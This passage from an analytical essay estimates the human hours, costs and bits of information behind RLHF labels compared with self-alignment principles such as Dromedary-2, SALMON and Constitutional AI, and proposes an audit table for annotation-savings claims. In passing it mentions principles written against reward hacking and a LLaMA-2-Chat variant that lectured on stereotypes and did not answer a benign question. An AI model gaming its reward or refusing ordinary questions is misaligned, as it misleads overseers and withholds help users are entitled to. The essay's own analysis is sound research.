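The lowest figures come from people judging short texts. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project on simulating human feedback, paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour to choose between two answers to each of 10,000 instructions. The set cost $3,000, or 30 cents per comparison, which covers about 51 seconds of work at that wage. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) had annotators from the data-labelling company Surge AI choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) paid workers $16.50 an hour, and they took about six minutes to judge four answers to one question,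 or about a minute for each of the six possible pairs.

Annotators take longer to compare longer texts. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed annotators who compared two long answers to a deliberately difficult question about a document. *WebGPT* (2021) gives times for contractors, most of whom had a degree, who compared answers a model had researched on the web.

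The most expensive labour is in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which had 51 practising lawyers assess model-written legal documents. Some worked for free through their firms, so Yang and colleagues valued everyone's time at $1,000 an hour for lawyers at large firms and $125 for those recruited through the data company Snorkel AI.

| Source | What people compared | Time per comparison | Cost per comparison |
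|---|---|---|---|
| *AlpacaFarm* | Two answers to an instruction | about 51 seconds, inferred from pay | $0.30 |
| *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* | Two short summaries | 61.5 seconds | – |
| *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* | Four answers, counted as six pairs | about 1 minute | about $0.28 |
| Yang and colleagues | Two legal documents | 1.92 minutes (median) | $4 or $32 |
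| CH-Wang and colleagues | Two long answers about a document | 7 minutes | – |
| *WebGPT* | Two answers researched on the web | about 10 minutes | – |

The lawyers were surprisingly quick, partly because each compared three documents for the same task in all three possible pairs. From the second pair on, they had already read at least one of the two documents. Yang and colleagues also suspect that some lawyers used shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document.

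However, multiplying the median time by the number of items underestimates the total, because slow items add a lot to the total but barely affect the median. The lawyers also scored documents against rubrics, at a median of 4.73 minutes each. If all 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores had taken their median times, the total would be about 170 hours, but the lawyers actually spent 242. That figure excludes 56 records of more than half an hour. The longest was 3,244 minutes, presumably because someone left the page open. Two of the other projects also dropped unusually long times, which removes breaks but probably some hard cases too.

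Writing a demonstration takes longer than choosing between two responses. The Surge AI annotators took 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary, about three times as long as for a comparison, although the summaries averaged 41 tokens. A *WebGPT* demonstration took around 15 minutes.

These times give a rough total for InstructGPT. Its 12,725 demonstrations would have taken about 700 hours at the speed of the summary writers, or 3,200 at the speed of WebGPT's contractors. Its 33,207 rankings would have taken about 3,300 hours if each took six minutes, the time it took to judge four answers. The total is between 4,000 and 6,500 hours, or roughly two to three years of full-time work for one person. The unlabelled prompts in the "77K" add nothing to this total.

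Developers who buy labels pay more than the crowdworker figures suggest. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. If a label takes two minutes, $1 per label works out to $30 an hour. The price presumably also covers a vendor's recruitment, management and profit, so it is a poor guide to how long annotators worked.

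A judgement from a leading model costs less than a cent by the same estimate. SALMON uses about 9,800 prompts, ten principles and two orderings, which gives about 196,000 machine judgements if each prompt has one pair of responses. At a cent each, they would cost less than $2,000. The hours formula doesn't include this cost or the cost of the computing that both methods need for training.

### A break-even example

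Suppose a team replaces 30,000 comparisons with written principles. At two minutes each, the comparisons would have taken 1,000 hours, or 25 forty-hour weeks for one researcher. Two minutes is a reasonable middle figure because it is close to the lawyers' median, about twice the time for short answers and well below the time for long ones.

| Comparisons | At 1 minute | At 2 minutes | At 7 minutes |
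|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 500 hours | 1,000 hours | 3,500 hours |
| 1,418,091 (LLaMA-2-Chat) | 23,600 hours | 47,300 hours | 165,400 hours |

For LLaMA-2-Chat, two minutes may well be too low, since Meta's annotators also wrote the prompt and held a conversation before choosing.

The items that self-alignment papers count hardly affect the break-even point. Dromedary's 41 new items would take about one week to write, even at an hour each. The researchers would have to spend another 24 weeks on unreported drafting and reading to cancel the saving on 30,000 comparisons.

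Five people could spend 1,000 hours rewriting prompts and checking outputs in five weeks. Matching the hours spent on LLaMA-2-Chat's labels would take one researcher almost 24 years at 2,000 hours a year. Unreported development could therefore cancel out the hours saved compared with a small set of labels, but could hardly do so compared with the largest.

Nothing in the Dromedary or SALMON papers suggests that the prompt work took close to 1,000 hours, which is 50 times what Schulhoff recorded for one prompt.

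An hour of a researcher's time usually costs more than an hour of an annotator's. Measured in money, the break-even point is

break-even researcher hours = N × t × (annotator's hourly cost / researcher's hourly cost)

where N is the number of comparisons and t the time for each. Take the $21 an hour that AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers earned, and assume that a researcher costs four times as much, or $84. The 30,000 comparisons then cost $21,000, which pays for only 250 hours of research, or about six weeks. Four researchers would use that up in less than two weeks. LLaMA-2-Chat's comparisons would cost about $1 million, enough for 11,800 hours, which is still nearly six years.

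Self-alignment could cost more than a small, cheap set of labels if well-paid people do a fairly modest amount of work on its prompts.

Two things raise the break-even point again. First, real contracts are larger than the one in this example. Lambert gives about $500,000 over six weeks as the size of a *smaller* contract for preference data, which would pay for almost 6,000 hours of research at $84 an hour. Second, the example sets D and R to zero for RLHF, but RLHF developers also have to write guidelines and train annotators.

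Annotators can also earn more than researchers. If the annotators are lawyers at $125 an hour, 1,000 hours of comparisons cost as much as 1,500 hours of research. But the researchers probably couldn't write good principles without the lawyers' help, so both methods would include lawyers' time.

### Rule writing against annotation

Ngai and Yarowsky (2000) made the closest thing to a direct comparison of these two kinds of work in *Rule Writing or Annotation*. They asked whether people building a language tool should spend their time writing rules or labelling examples. The task was to bracket simple noun phrases, such as "the man" in "the man ran".

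Both groups began with the same 100 correctly bracketed sentences. Seven graduate students in computer science then bracketed more sentences by hand, 50 at a time, and a program learned from their work. Another 17 computer science students wrote rules for inserting and moving brackets, in a notation that matches patterns of words. They could test each rule on the 100 sentences. The software logged every change, so Ngai and Yarowsky could plot accuracy against minutes of human work for each person.

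Annotation did better on average than rule writing at every amount of time, and the difference was statistically significant up to at least two and a half hours. The comparison even favoured the rule writers, because Ngai and Yarowsky used all seven annotators but only the six best rule writers. Labels from several people can easily be combined, but Ngai and Yarowsky noted that rule writers have to keep track of how each new rule interacts with the earlier ones, which limits how far a list can grow.

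This doesn't mean that preference labels beat principles today. A pattern-matching rule does only what its symbols specify, but a principle can be much vaguer because the model has already learned from its training text roughly what "ethical" or "concise" means. Even keyword rules can win on a suitable task, as Zhang and colleagues found. Principles can also conflict, though, so the problem of interacting rules still applies.

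The most transferable part is the design, which gives both groups the same starting material, logs their time and measures what each group achieves per hour. No published study seems to have used this design to compare principles with preference labels.

Yang and colleagues made part of this conversion by having lawyers either compare documents or score them against a rubric. The researchers had deliberately created the documents at three quality levels. Comparisons favoured the better document 66.9 percent of the time, against 54.2 percent for rubric scores, and took less than half as long. However, better documents also tended to be longer. The researchers reversed the lengths in a follow-up test and estimated that about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. The timings also omit the work of writing the rubrics. A team could spread that work over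 many more judgements by having a model apply the rubrics.

Research on active learning has the same problem with units. In active learning, a program chooses which examples people should label next, usually those with the least certain predictions. Ngai and Yarowsky used it in their experiment, and in a test on existing data it halved the amount of labelled text needed for a given accuracy, though labelling half as much text doesn't necessarily take half the work. In *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation* (2008), Haertel, Ringger and colleagues point out that such research traditionally treated every item as equally costly. They timed annotators, built a model of hourly cost from the results, and found that the best technique depended on how they measured cost.

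Measuring hours can also change how annotators rank. In Ngai and Yarowsky's experiment, programs that learned from the fastest annotators tended to be less accurate than others given the same number of sentences, but those annotators were much more competitive per hour of work. Ranking alignment methods by hours instead of number of items could likewise change their order.

### Counting bits

Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues) and the Dromedary paper (Sun and colleagues) both remark that their principles involve only a small number of bits of information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In principle, a written rule and a preference label can both be measured in bits and compared.

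Dromedary's principles and exemplars take up about 1,800 tokens, and its base model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If every token were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 32,000 bits, or about 15:

1,800 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 27,000 bits

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, so LLaMA-2-Chat's 1,418,091 labels hold at most 1,418,091 bits. That maximum is about 50 times the information in the 21 principles and exemplars. When counted as items, however, the labels outnumber the principles and exemplars by about 68,000 to 1.

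Both limits are loose because English text is predictable. A token to which a good language model assigns a probability of one in eight carries only three bits. If tokens averaged three bits, Dromedary's text would hold 5,400 bits.

Labels are noisy. Any two annotators in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* agreed 70 percent of the time on average. If one response in each pair really is better and annotators make mistakes independently, each of them is wrong about 18 percent of the time. The information in a label with error rate e is then

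1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

which comes to 0.31 bits. At that rate, 1,418,091 labels hold about 440,000 bits. With both corrections the ratio is about 80 to 1, though other plausible assumptions would give something else. Many labels also repeat what earlier labels have already taught the model, which lowers the total further.

The answer depends far more on what is counted. If we include Meta's four-step ratings of how much better the chosen response was, each label could carry up to three bits. The 27,540 demonstrations could hold up to 36 million bits if they averaged 88 tokens, like InstructGPT's answers to customers' prompts. That is about 25 times the total for all 1.4 million labels at one bit each. But the demonstrations took less work, about 6,900 hours at 15 minutes each, compared with 47,300 hours for the labels.

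Bits are a poor measure of effort for the same reason. A random string of 1,800 tokens holds the most information possible for its length but takes no thought to write. SALMON's rule against self-praise is only eight words long, but somebody had to read a model's outputs before writing it. A comparison yields at most one bit, whether it takes 51 seconds or ten minutes.

They don't measure usefulness either. CH-Wang and colleagues trained two models on 277 preference pairs each. The first model's pairs were ordinary ones. For the second, annotators marked the passages they disliked and gave reasons, the model rewrote those passages one at a time, and each pair consisted of the text before and after a rewrite. Human raters put the second model well above the first, at 1620 against 1465 on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head wins. An automated judge found an even larger gap.

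In both cases, the model learned from each pair only which of two texts was better. But the rewrites also used the annotators' marks, which had added just 9 percent to their time. Annotating two responses this way produced 10.4 pairs on average instead of one, so the method was more than nine times as fast per pair. CH-Wang and colleagues themselves warn against simply counting pairs, since some kinds may be worth more than others.

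A principle that contains few bits of information can have a large effect because it refers to something the model has already learned. The word "ethical" is short, but a model that had never read about ethics could not use it. This also helps to explain why Kundu and colleagues' general principle succeeded.

A bit count also doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and machine-made preference data as the reverse. Annotators' random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of labels, but a model that misapplies a principle keeps making the same mistake.

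Bai, Sun and their colleagues concluded, more modestly, that the small number of bits was a reason to examine the principles thoroughly. Dromedary's principles and exemplars run to about 1,000 words and take a few minutes to read, whereas reading 1.4 million comparisons would take most of a career.

### Choosing a unit and spreading the cost

| Unit | What it is good for |
|---|---|
| Items | Comparing two projects that collect the same kind of label in the same way |
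| Words or tokens | Estimating how much text an outsider must read to check the supervision |
| Hours | Comparing the human work behind different methods |
| Money | Deciding which method a particular team can afford |
| Bits | Setting a rough ceiling on how much a text or a set of labels can specify |

Hours are the best unit for a claim about annotation effort. Cost depends on wages and vendors, but if a paper reports the hours and who worked them, readers can calculate the cost at their own rates.

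The average number of hours per model depends on how many models share the one-time work. If a team spends F hours once and v hours on each model, the average over m models is F/m + v. The method with the larger F can still have the lower average if its v is smaller and m is large enough.

Ngai and Yarowsky saw an advantage in annotation because better programs can learn more from old labels. A correctly bracketed sentence stays correct whatever program learns from it, while a list of rules stays the same until someone revises it.

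With assistants the advantage may be reversed. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, because different models write differently. Labels on an old model's responses may therefore do little to correct a new model's mistakes. Demonstrations stay useful for longer, since their use doesn't depend on what the current model tends to write. Principles can go straight into a new model's prompt, as most of Dromedary's did for Dromedary-2, but Sun and colleagues made some revisions for the second model, so v was not zero.

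Suppose a team spends 1,000 hours developing principles for its first model and 200 hours revising them for each later one. A second team spends 1,000 hours on new labels for every model. Both teams have spent the same amount of time after one model, but after five the first has spent 1,800 hours and the second 5,000. If the second team could reuse its labels without loss, it would have spent only 1,000 hours, fewer than the first. The existing evidence lies somewhere between these cases, because Meta reused public preferences for Llama 2 but still collected new ones.

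## What human-feedback training leaves uncounted, and whether the results match

The break-even example left out the time that RLHF developers spend writing rules, revising them and reading the model's output. Counting labels misses this work, as counting principles does, so an auditor has to look for it in both RLHF and self-alignment.

### The work behind the labels

Annotators need written instructions, which can be longer than a set of principles. Ouyang and colleagues print about 700 words of InstructGPT's instructions, more than twice the length of Dromedary's 16 principles. Much of the text resembles a list of principles. For example, annotators are told to mark down rambling answers and, in most cases, to put harmlessness and truthfulness above helpfulness.

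That version was for the final evaluation. For the training labels, annotators had put helpfulness first. OpenAI also revised the instructions during the project, partly because some were confusing and partly because the researchers were still working out what they wanted to measure. They dropped a question about whether a response was "potentially harmful" because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the response. Researchers write principles through the same cycle of drafting, reading and rewording.

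Developers also have to find suitable annotators. OpenAI's researchers labelled a set of texts themselves and chose contractors whose labels mostly matched theirs. Meta gave candidates four tests, which *Llama 2* describes in enough detail for readers to estimate how long they took.

| Test | What candidates did | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style | 50 minutes (Meta's figure) |
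| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, including two written answers | 110 minutes |
| 3 | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | 62 minutes |
| 4 | Written answers to at least six prompts | 90 minutes |

The last three estimates assume two minutes for a judgement and 15 for a written answer. The total is about five hours for each person who passed, not counting the candidates who failed or the Meta staff who marked the answers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Meta doesn't report how many annotators it hired, and questions whether the tests applied to preference labellers. The tests probably did, since two of them included ranking.

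*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that hiring good annotators isn't enough, because people will start making random choices to save effort if nobody monitors them. At Meta, content managers reviewed annotations, corrected small faults and sent back bad answers with written feedback. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of new annotations for the next generation of models, with a quality analysis that Meta used to improve its prompts and advise annotators.

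Teams never train on some of the labels they collect. Lambert expects them to discard a larger share of the early batches in a contract, while they are still deciding what they want, and thinks the industry has probably "wasted" millions of dollars on unused data. A published total that covers only the training data omits these labels, much as a count of principles omits discarded drafts.

RLHF researchers also read outputs, and in two cases Meta's team did so without adding to its label count. The team compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own and found that the model's were often competitive, so they moved annotation effort from demonstrations to preference labels. They later noticed that the third RLHF version of LLaMA-2-Chat had become worse at rhyming, so they changed the training to include the best responses from all earlier versions, which they say fixed the problem.

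LLaMA-2-Chat also learned from written rules. In a technique called context distillation, Meta placed instructions before risky prompts, such as never to give an insensitive answer, then trained the model on the resulting answers without the instructions. This is very similar to Dromedary's principle engraving, but SALMON's comparison table has no column for it. Context distillation also needed inspection. For example, when a user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are "fat and lazy", the model without this training explained that the symbol came from a 19th-century cartoon, while the model with it warned against stereotypes and didn't answer the question.

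By contrast, the earlier estimate of 700 to 3,200 hours for InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations is probably too high, because some of them reuse the same writing. Early in the project, contractors wrote an instruction with several worked examples, and OpenAI turned each set into several training items by sampling different examples.

### The case for counting only the final text

One can accept all of this and still defend the short count. If both methods involve hidden development work, leaving it out of both counts may do little harm. The effort that matters is arguably what the next team has to supply, and that team can copy 31 principles from an appendix without repeating the failed attempts behind them. Readers can also criticize a short text in a way they can't criticize labels. For example, anyone can object to the SALMON principle that asks for extensive detail.

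The last point is an advantage, although the fair comparison is with the instructions given to annotators, which are also short enough to read. But developers rarely publish those instructions, and Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that people outside a lab normally never see them. OpenAI released InstructGPT's full instructions in 2022 and later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

Reading the rules doesn't show how they were applied. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed only about 73 percent of the time, despite detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. In SALMON, the assistant turned ten principles into thousands of judgements that people would struggle to review. A critic can dispute the word "ethical" in a principle, but has to examine the judgements or the finished model to see how the assistant applied it.

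### When the omissions cancel

Let C be the hours behind the counted items and U the uncounted hours, with H for human feedback and S for self-alignment. The true saving is

(C_H + U_H) − (C_S + U_S) = (C_H − C_S) + (U_H − U_S)

If self-alignment and RLHF have the same number of uncounted hours, the published saving in hours is correct. If RLHF has more, the published counts understate the saving.

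At two minutes each, LLaMA-2-Chat's preference labels took about 47,300 hours. Meta collected them in 14 weekly batches, which at that rate would have needed about 85 annotators working full time. Testing 85 people takes roughly 440 hours. If content managers also spent two minutes on each of the 27,540 demonstrations, that adds about 920 hours. The testing and the content managers' work alone come to about 1,360 hours, probably more than SALMON's prompt work.

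But leaving the same number of hours out of both totals changes the ratio between them, and self-alignment claims are so striking because of these ratios. The table below counts one hour for each of Dromedary-2's 37 exemplars and principles. The second row adds 500 hours of uncounted work to that total, a number chosen only for illustration.

| | LLaMA-2-Chat's preference labels | Dromedary-2 | Hours saved | Ratio |
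|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted items | 47,300 hours | 37 hours | 47,263 | about 1,280 to 1 |
| With uncounted work | 48,660 hours | 537 hours | 48,123 | about 90 to 1 |

Including the hidden work on both sides slightly increases the hours saved but cuts the ratio by a factor of 14, because 1,360 hours adds very little to the time spent on Meta's labels, while 500 hours would be nearly all of the work on Dromedary-2. Pointing out that RLHF has hidden work too is therefore a good defence of a claim about hours saved, but not of a claim that self-alignment needs a thousandth of the work.

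The defence can fail even when effort is measured in hours if the set of labels is small, such as the 10,000 comparisons in *AlpacaFarm* (about 140 hours). A simple crowdsourcing task may involve too little uncounted work to offset four weeks spent revising principles.

Some uncounted work is the same for both methods. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that combined human and AI labelling, the AI judges received almost the same guidelines as the human annotators, plus up to eight labelled examples. Writing those guidelines would have taken the same effort whoever applied them. Testing the finished assistant is also uncounted work that both methods require.

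### What the next team has to supply

Copying the final text works best for a team that wants similar behaviour from a similar model. Even Sun and colleagues rewrote all of their own Dromedary exemplars for Dromedary-2.

Adapting to a new domain may be harder than adapting to a new model. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) considers companies that adapt models for customers whose data they aren't allowed to read. The customer supplies principles for judging responses. Because the company can't look through the data to improve the prompt, the customer checks a small sample of the model's judgements (less than 0.1 percent) before the work continues. If the customer disagrees with many of them, someone has to refine the principles. Xu and colleagues never needed to do this in their experiments, but they used two well-known public datasets.

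Better-worded principles may not be enough for a new group of users. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) examined the internal activations of language models as they processed responses that people had chosen or rejected. One of the datasets was PRISM, which records the preferences of people from many cultures. In a base model, the average activations for PRISM's chosen and rejected responses were clearly different. In the version already trained as an assistant, the difference was much smaller or absent. Galatolo and Beloucif take this as a sign that such assistants are poor judges for people whose preferences differ from those used in training. If so, a team serving those people would need some new labels from them, however good its borrowed principles were.

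### Dromedary-2 against LLaMA-2-Chat

Using fewer labels is an advantage only if the resulting assistant is no worse. In 2023, Sun and colleagues compared Dromedary-2 with LLaMA-2-Chat on three chatbot tests, using GPT-4 as the judge in each. Dromedary-2 did better on Vicuna-Bench, a set of questions from Vicuna's developers. The table below shows the results of the other two tests. MT-Bench scores answers out of 10, including answers to a follow-up question. AlpacaEval measures how often the judge prefers an assistant's answers to those of Text-Davinci-003 on 805 prompts.

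| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Dromedary-2 | 7.37 | 88.32% |
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | 6.91 | – |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 6.88 | 92.66% |
| Guanaco 65B | 6.4 | 71.80% |

LLaMA-2-Chat beat Dromedary-2 on AlpacaEval and lost to it on the other two tests. According to the abstract, Dromedary-2 "significantly surpasses" LLaMA-2-Chat on various benchmarks, while the AlpacaEval result is in an appendix. The gap on AlpacaEval is about 35 of 805 prompts, or roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

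Sun and colleagues left human evaluation to future work. This matters because automated judges often favour long answers. Dromedary-2's training rewarded length on general questions, so some of its gain on MT-Bench may come from giving longer answers.

Tests with fixed answers avoid that problem, and Dromedary-2 did well on them. It scored 66.3 to LLaMA-2-Chat's 52.2 on a set of hard reasoning tasks that allowed step-by-step working, and 64.3 to 27.9 on questions in several languages. Their shared base model had already scored 63.5 on the multilingual questions, so most of that gap reflects ability LLaMA-2-Chat lost rather than an improvement from SALMON. On the reasoning tasks, though, Dromedary-2 also beat the base model's 57.7.

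In the table, the row for Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning is better evidence for alignment without preference labels than the row for the finished model. At that stage, the model had learned from answers it wrote with 17 principles and six exemplars in its prompt. It had not yet been trained with the reward model, which was pretrained on human preferences, but it still matched LLaMA-2-Chat on MT-Bench.

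Reinforcement learning then added 0.46 points. The gain was larger on the follow-up questions (6.34 to 6.96) than on the opening ones (7.48 to 7.77). Sun and colleagues combined judging principles, machine-made comparisons, reused preferences and bonuses, and didn't train versions that would separate their effects. They also applied SALMON to LLaMA-2-Chat for 100 steps, using principles for helpfulness only, and its score rose only from 6.88 to 6.95. Perhaps RLHF had already given LLaMA-2-Chat most of the improvement SALMON could provide, or perhaps the run was too short.

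The number of human labels that self-alignment replaces depends on the benchmark used to compare the assistants. Guanaco was trained on 9,846 demonstrations and no preference labels, using an older base model, and came within half a point of LLaMA-2-Chat on MT-Bench. If MT-Bench is the standard, RLHF's 1.4 million labels are the wrong baseline, because about 10,000 demonstrations achieve nearly the same score. On AlpacaEval, however, Guanaco was 21 points behind. Meta also found that its reward models were still improving as it added labels.

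The chatbot tests provide little evidence about safety, which was one of the two things Meta's labels were for. Sun and colleagues tested harmlessness on a different model, made by applying SALMON directly to the base model with principles written for harmlessness. On multiple-choice questions, this model chose the harmless answer 93 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for LLaMA-2-Chat and 91 percent for the untouched base model. This part of the test has only 58 questions, so the SALMON model's score differed from each of the others by one question. That is too small a test to show whether SALMON helped or how far it trailed LLaMA-2-Chat. The test also measures only which answer a model picks, and a model that picks well can still write something harmful.

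### Newer comparisons of AI and human feedback

In a cleaner experiment, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained the same model twice, once on labels from people and once on labels from a model, and asked people to compare the results. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review of training methods, the raters had no significant preference between the two versions on summarisation or helpful dialogue, but rated the version trained on AI feedback as more harmless. The same review describes another 2024 project in which AI feedback improved harmlessness but sometimes made answers less correct, so its researchers recommended combining human and AI feedback.

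Xu and colleagues combined AI and human labelling in *RLTHF* and measured how much human labelling was still needed. A language model first labels every pair of responses, and a reward model trains on those labels. Labels that fit the reward model's scores poorly are more likely to be wrong, so people check pairs with such labels. A new reward model then trains on the corrected labels, and the cycle repeats.

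On HH-RLHF and a dataset of summaries, this matched the accuracy of full human annotation with 6 to 7 percent of the human labels, a saving of about 15 to 1. That ratio is much smaller than those in the SALMON table, but it is a better guide to what AI feedback can save, because Xu and colleagues set a quality target and counted the labels needed to reach it. They also report that models trained on the corrected labels outperformed models trained on the full human set. "Accuracy" here means agreement with existing human choices, and the 6 to 7 percent excludes the time spent writing principles and examples for the model.

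Galatolo and Beloucif needed even fewer labels. They trained a very small classifier on a model's activations, using up to 500 human-labelled pairs, and had it label as many as 50,000 more. Models trained on those labels did better than models trained directly on the original 500. In most settings, they were competitive with models trained on 50 to 100 times as many original labels.

They also tested what happens without any human labels, by asking five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge the pairs themselves.

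| Dataset | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 49.6% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 50.2% | 71.2% |
| Nectar | 49.8% | 89.9% |

The largest model did well on UltraFeedback and Nectar, but GPT-4 labeled both datasets, so a high score there shows agreement with GPT-4. On HH-RLHF, where people made the choices, none of the five did meaningfully better than guessing. The small classifier reached 57 to 62 percent, close to the 63 percent agreement rate between annotators.

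Those HH-RLHF scores may understate AI judges' ability. Sun and colleagues asked their much larger assistant which response in each pair was more helpful. It did far better than chance on the helpfulness pairs but matched people's choices on only 44.2 percent of the harmlessness pairs, because the more helpful response is often the more harmful one. A judge that applies one standard to both kinds of pair can therefore score near 50 percent overall.

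Galatolo and Beloucif's main results have a related weakness. They used a 14-billion-parameter model to compare the trained assistants, but the model of that size in their own test couldn't predict people's choices on HH-RLHF. These comparisons are therefore weak evidence that people would find the assistants equally good.

None of these experiments covers the strongest current assistants. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF now use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of human preference data. But the mix of human and AI preferences behind the latest models is unknown, and Lambert says developers still need human-written data for unfamiliar work in fields such as healthcare and law.

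## How to report or audit an annotation-savings claim

Most of what a reader needs to judge a savings claim fits in one table, with a row for each human input. An input is anything people wrote, labelled, set or read that changed the trained model. Authors can fill in the table as they work, and a reviewer can reconstruct much of it afterwards:

1. Write down the exact claim, the unit it uses and the system it is compared with.
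2. Trace every model in the pipeline back to its prompts, labels and starting model, and give each human input a row.
3. Write "unknown" wherever the paper and code don't settle an entry. A blank cell looks too much like a zero.
4. Fill in a second table for the other system, since RLHF has uncounted work too.
5. Replace the unknowns with the largest plausible figures and see whether the claim survives.
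6. Rewrite the claim so that it covers only what survived.

The columns differ in how easily an outsider can fill them in.

| Column | What to enter | Can an outsider fill it in later? |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Items, with the unit | Yes, if the authors published the text or data |
| Words | Length of the text | Yes, from the same files |
| Author | Who wrote or labelled it | Usually, from papers about the datasets |
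| New or reused | Whether people made it for this project | Usually |
| Hours | Time spent drafting, testing and reading | No, this needs a log |
| Revisions | Versions that someone tried | Partly, from commit histories and older papers |
| Outputs read first? | Whether anyone read responses before changing the text, and how many | Sometimes whether, but hardly ever how many |

The reported hours should include time spent choosing and cleaning data. Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, divides the cost of training data into labelling, curation, computing, delay and risk. An annotation count covers at most the labelling.

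### The table for Dromedary-2

"Unknown" below means that the SALMON paper doesn't settle the entry, and a dash means that the column doesn't apply.

| Human input | Number | Words | Author | New or reused | Hours | Revisions | Outputs read first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for answering | 17 | about 300 | developers | 16 reused, 1 new | unknown | at least 1 | unknown |
| Exemplars | 6 | about 1,100 | developers, FastChat | 5 rewritten, 1 mostly copied | unknown | at least 1 for five of them | unknown |
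| Principles for comparing responses | 10 | about 210 | developers | new | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Negative versions of those ten | 10 | unknown | developers | new | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Principles for reinforcement learning | 14 | about 300 | developers | new, 5 shared with the ten | unknown | at least 1 | unknown |
| Principles against reward hacking | 3 | 8 in the one on self-praise | developers | new | unknown | unknown | yes, number unknown |
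| Templates for judging responses | at least 2 | about 65 in one | developers | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Bonuses and sampling rates | at least 5 settings | – | developers | new | unknown | unknown | yes, for the language bonus |
| Examples teaching the model its name | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| HH-RLHF preferences | 160,000 | unknown | crowdworkers | reused | unknown | – | – |
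| SHP preferences | 160,000 | unknown | Reddit users | reused | unknown | – | – |
| Prompts | about 157,500 | unknown | chatbot users, volunteers, Databricks staff, dataset builders | reused | unknown | – | – |

The published headline claim comes from three entries in the "Number" column (17, 14 and 6). Every entry in the "Hours" column is unknown. Some of the other gaps are easier to fill, because anyone can download HH-RLHF and count its words.

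A word count also shows that more than a quarter of the exemplar text came from another project, since the answer copied from FastChat is about 300 words long. The judging template is a smaller omission, but Sun and colleagues titled part of it "Annotation Guideline", the term an RLHF team would use for its instructions to crowdworkers.

For step 5, suppose the new work took 1,000 hours, which is probably far too high. LLaMA-2-Chat's preference labels took an estimated 47,300 hours, so Dromedary-2 would still save more than 46,000 hours, but the ratio would drop to about 47 to 1.

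The claim in SALMON's abstract, about six exemplars and 31 principles, needs three sentences to be accurate:

Sun and colleagues trained Dromedary-2 without collecting new preference labels, using 39 principles, negative versions of ten of them, and six exemplars, one mostly copied from another project. They also used 320,000 existing human preferences. They wrote three of the principles after reading some of the model's responses, but did not report how many. With GPT-4 as the judge, Dromedary-2 beat LLaMA-2-Chat on two of three chatbot tests.

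This is still an impressive result.

### The same check on Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues claim in their abstract that principles provide the only human oversight. In their introduction, they narrow this and say they "largely eliminate direct human supervision for harmlessness". But they also write there that human supervision will come entirely from the principles and a few examples, so a reader could quote the introduction for either the narrow or the broad claim.

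A table for Constitutional AI would have rows for the principles, worked examples, red-team prompts, helpfulness comparisons and limits on label probabilities, all with hours unknown. It would also need one for the instructions to crowdworkers, which affect the paper's main comparison.

In that comparison, crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained on AI feedback to one trained on human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues had told them to favour a response that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels were collected earlier, when workers were told only to choose the more harmless response, and this probably taught the assistant trained on them to be evasive. Some of the lead may therefore come from better instructions rather than from replacing people with a model. Bai and colleagues disclose the change, but a reader who compares only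 label counts will miss it.

Their claim about supervision could read:

> Bai and colleagues trained an assistant to be harmless without using human labels for harm. They guided it with 32 principles and a set of worked examples, and reworded some principles after seeing its replies. They used 135,296 human comparisons to make it helpful, and crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful replies.

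### "Unsupervised" papers in computer vision

The word "unsupervised" causes a similar problem in computer vision. Lao (2026), in the ICML paper *Position*, argues that unlabelled data can still carry human supervision, because people decide which pictures to take and which to put in a dataset. A web search for tigers, for example, mostly returns animals in standard poses in the middle of the frame. Lao wants authors to say which parts of a method need no labels and which depend on human choices like these.

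The main evidence comes from CVPR, a leading vision conference. Lao inspected by hand all 287 of its papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title, checking whether each method relied on a pretrained model from outside the paper's own contribution. The share of methods that did so rose steadily, and a few model families, including DINO and CLIP, accounted for much of this reliance.

Lao describes the trend without giving an overall share, but other figures in the paper allow an estimate. An automated classifier, checked against the hand inspection, reached 91.5 percent precision, 81.8 percent recall and 86.9 percent accuracy. Let p be the share of papers that relied on an outside model. The classifier missed 0.182p of the papers and wrongly flagged about 0.076p. Together these errors must make up the 13.1 percent it got wrong:

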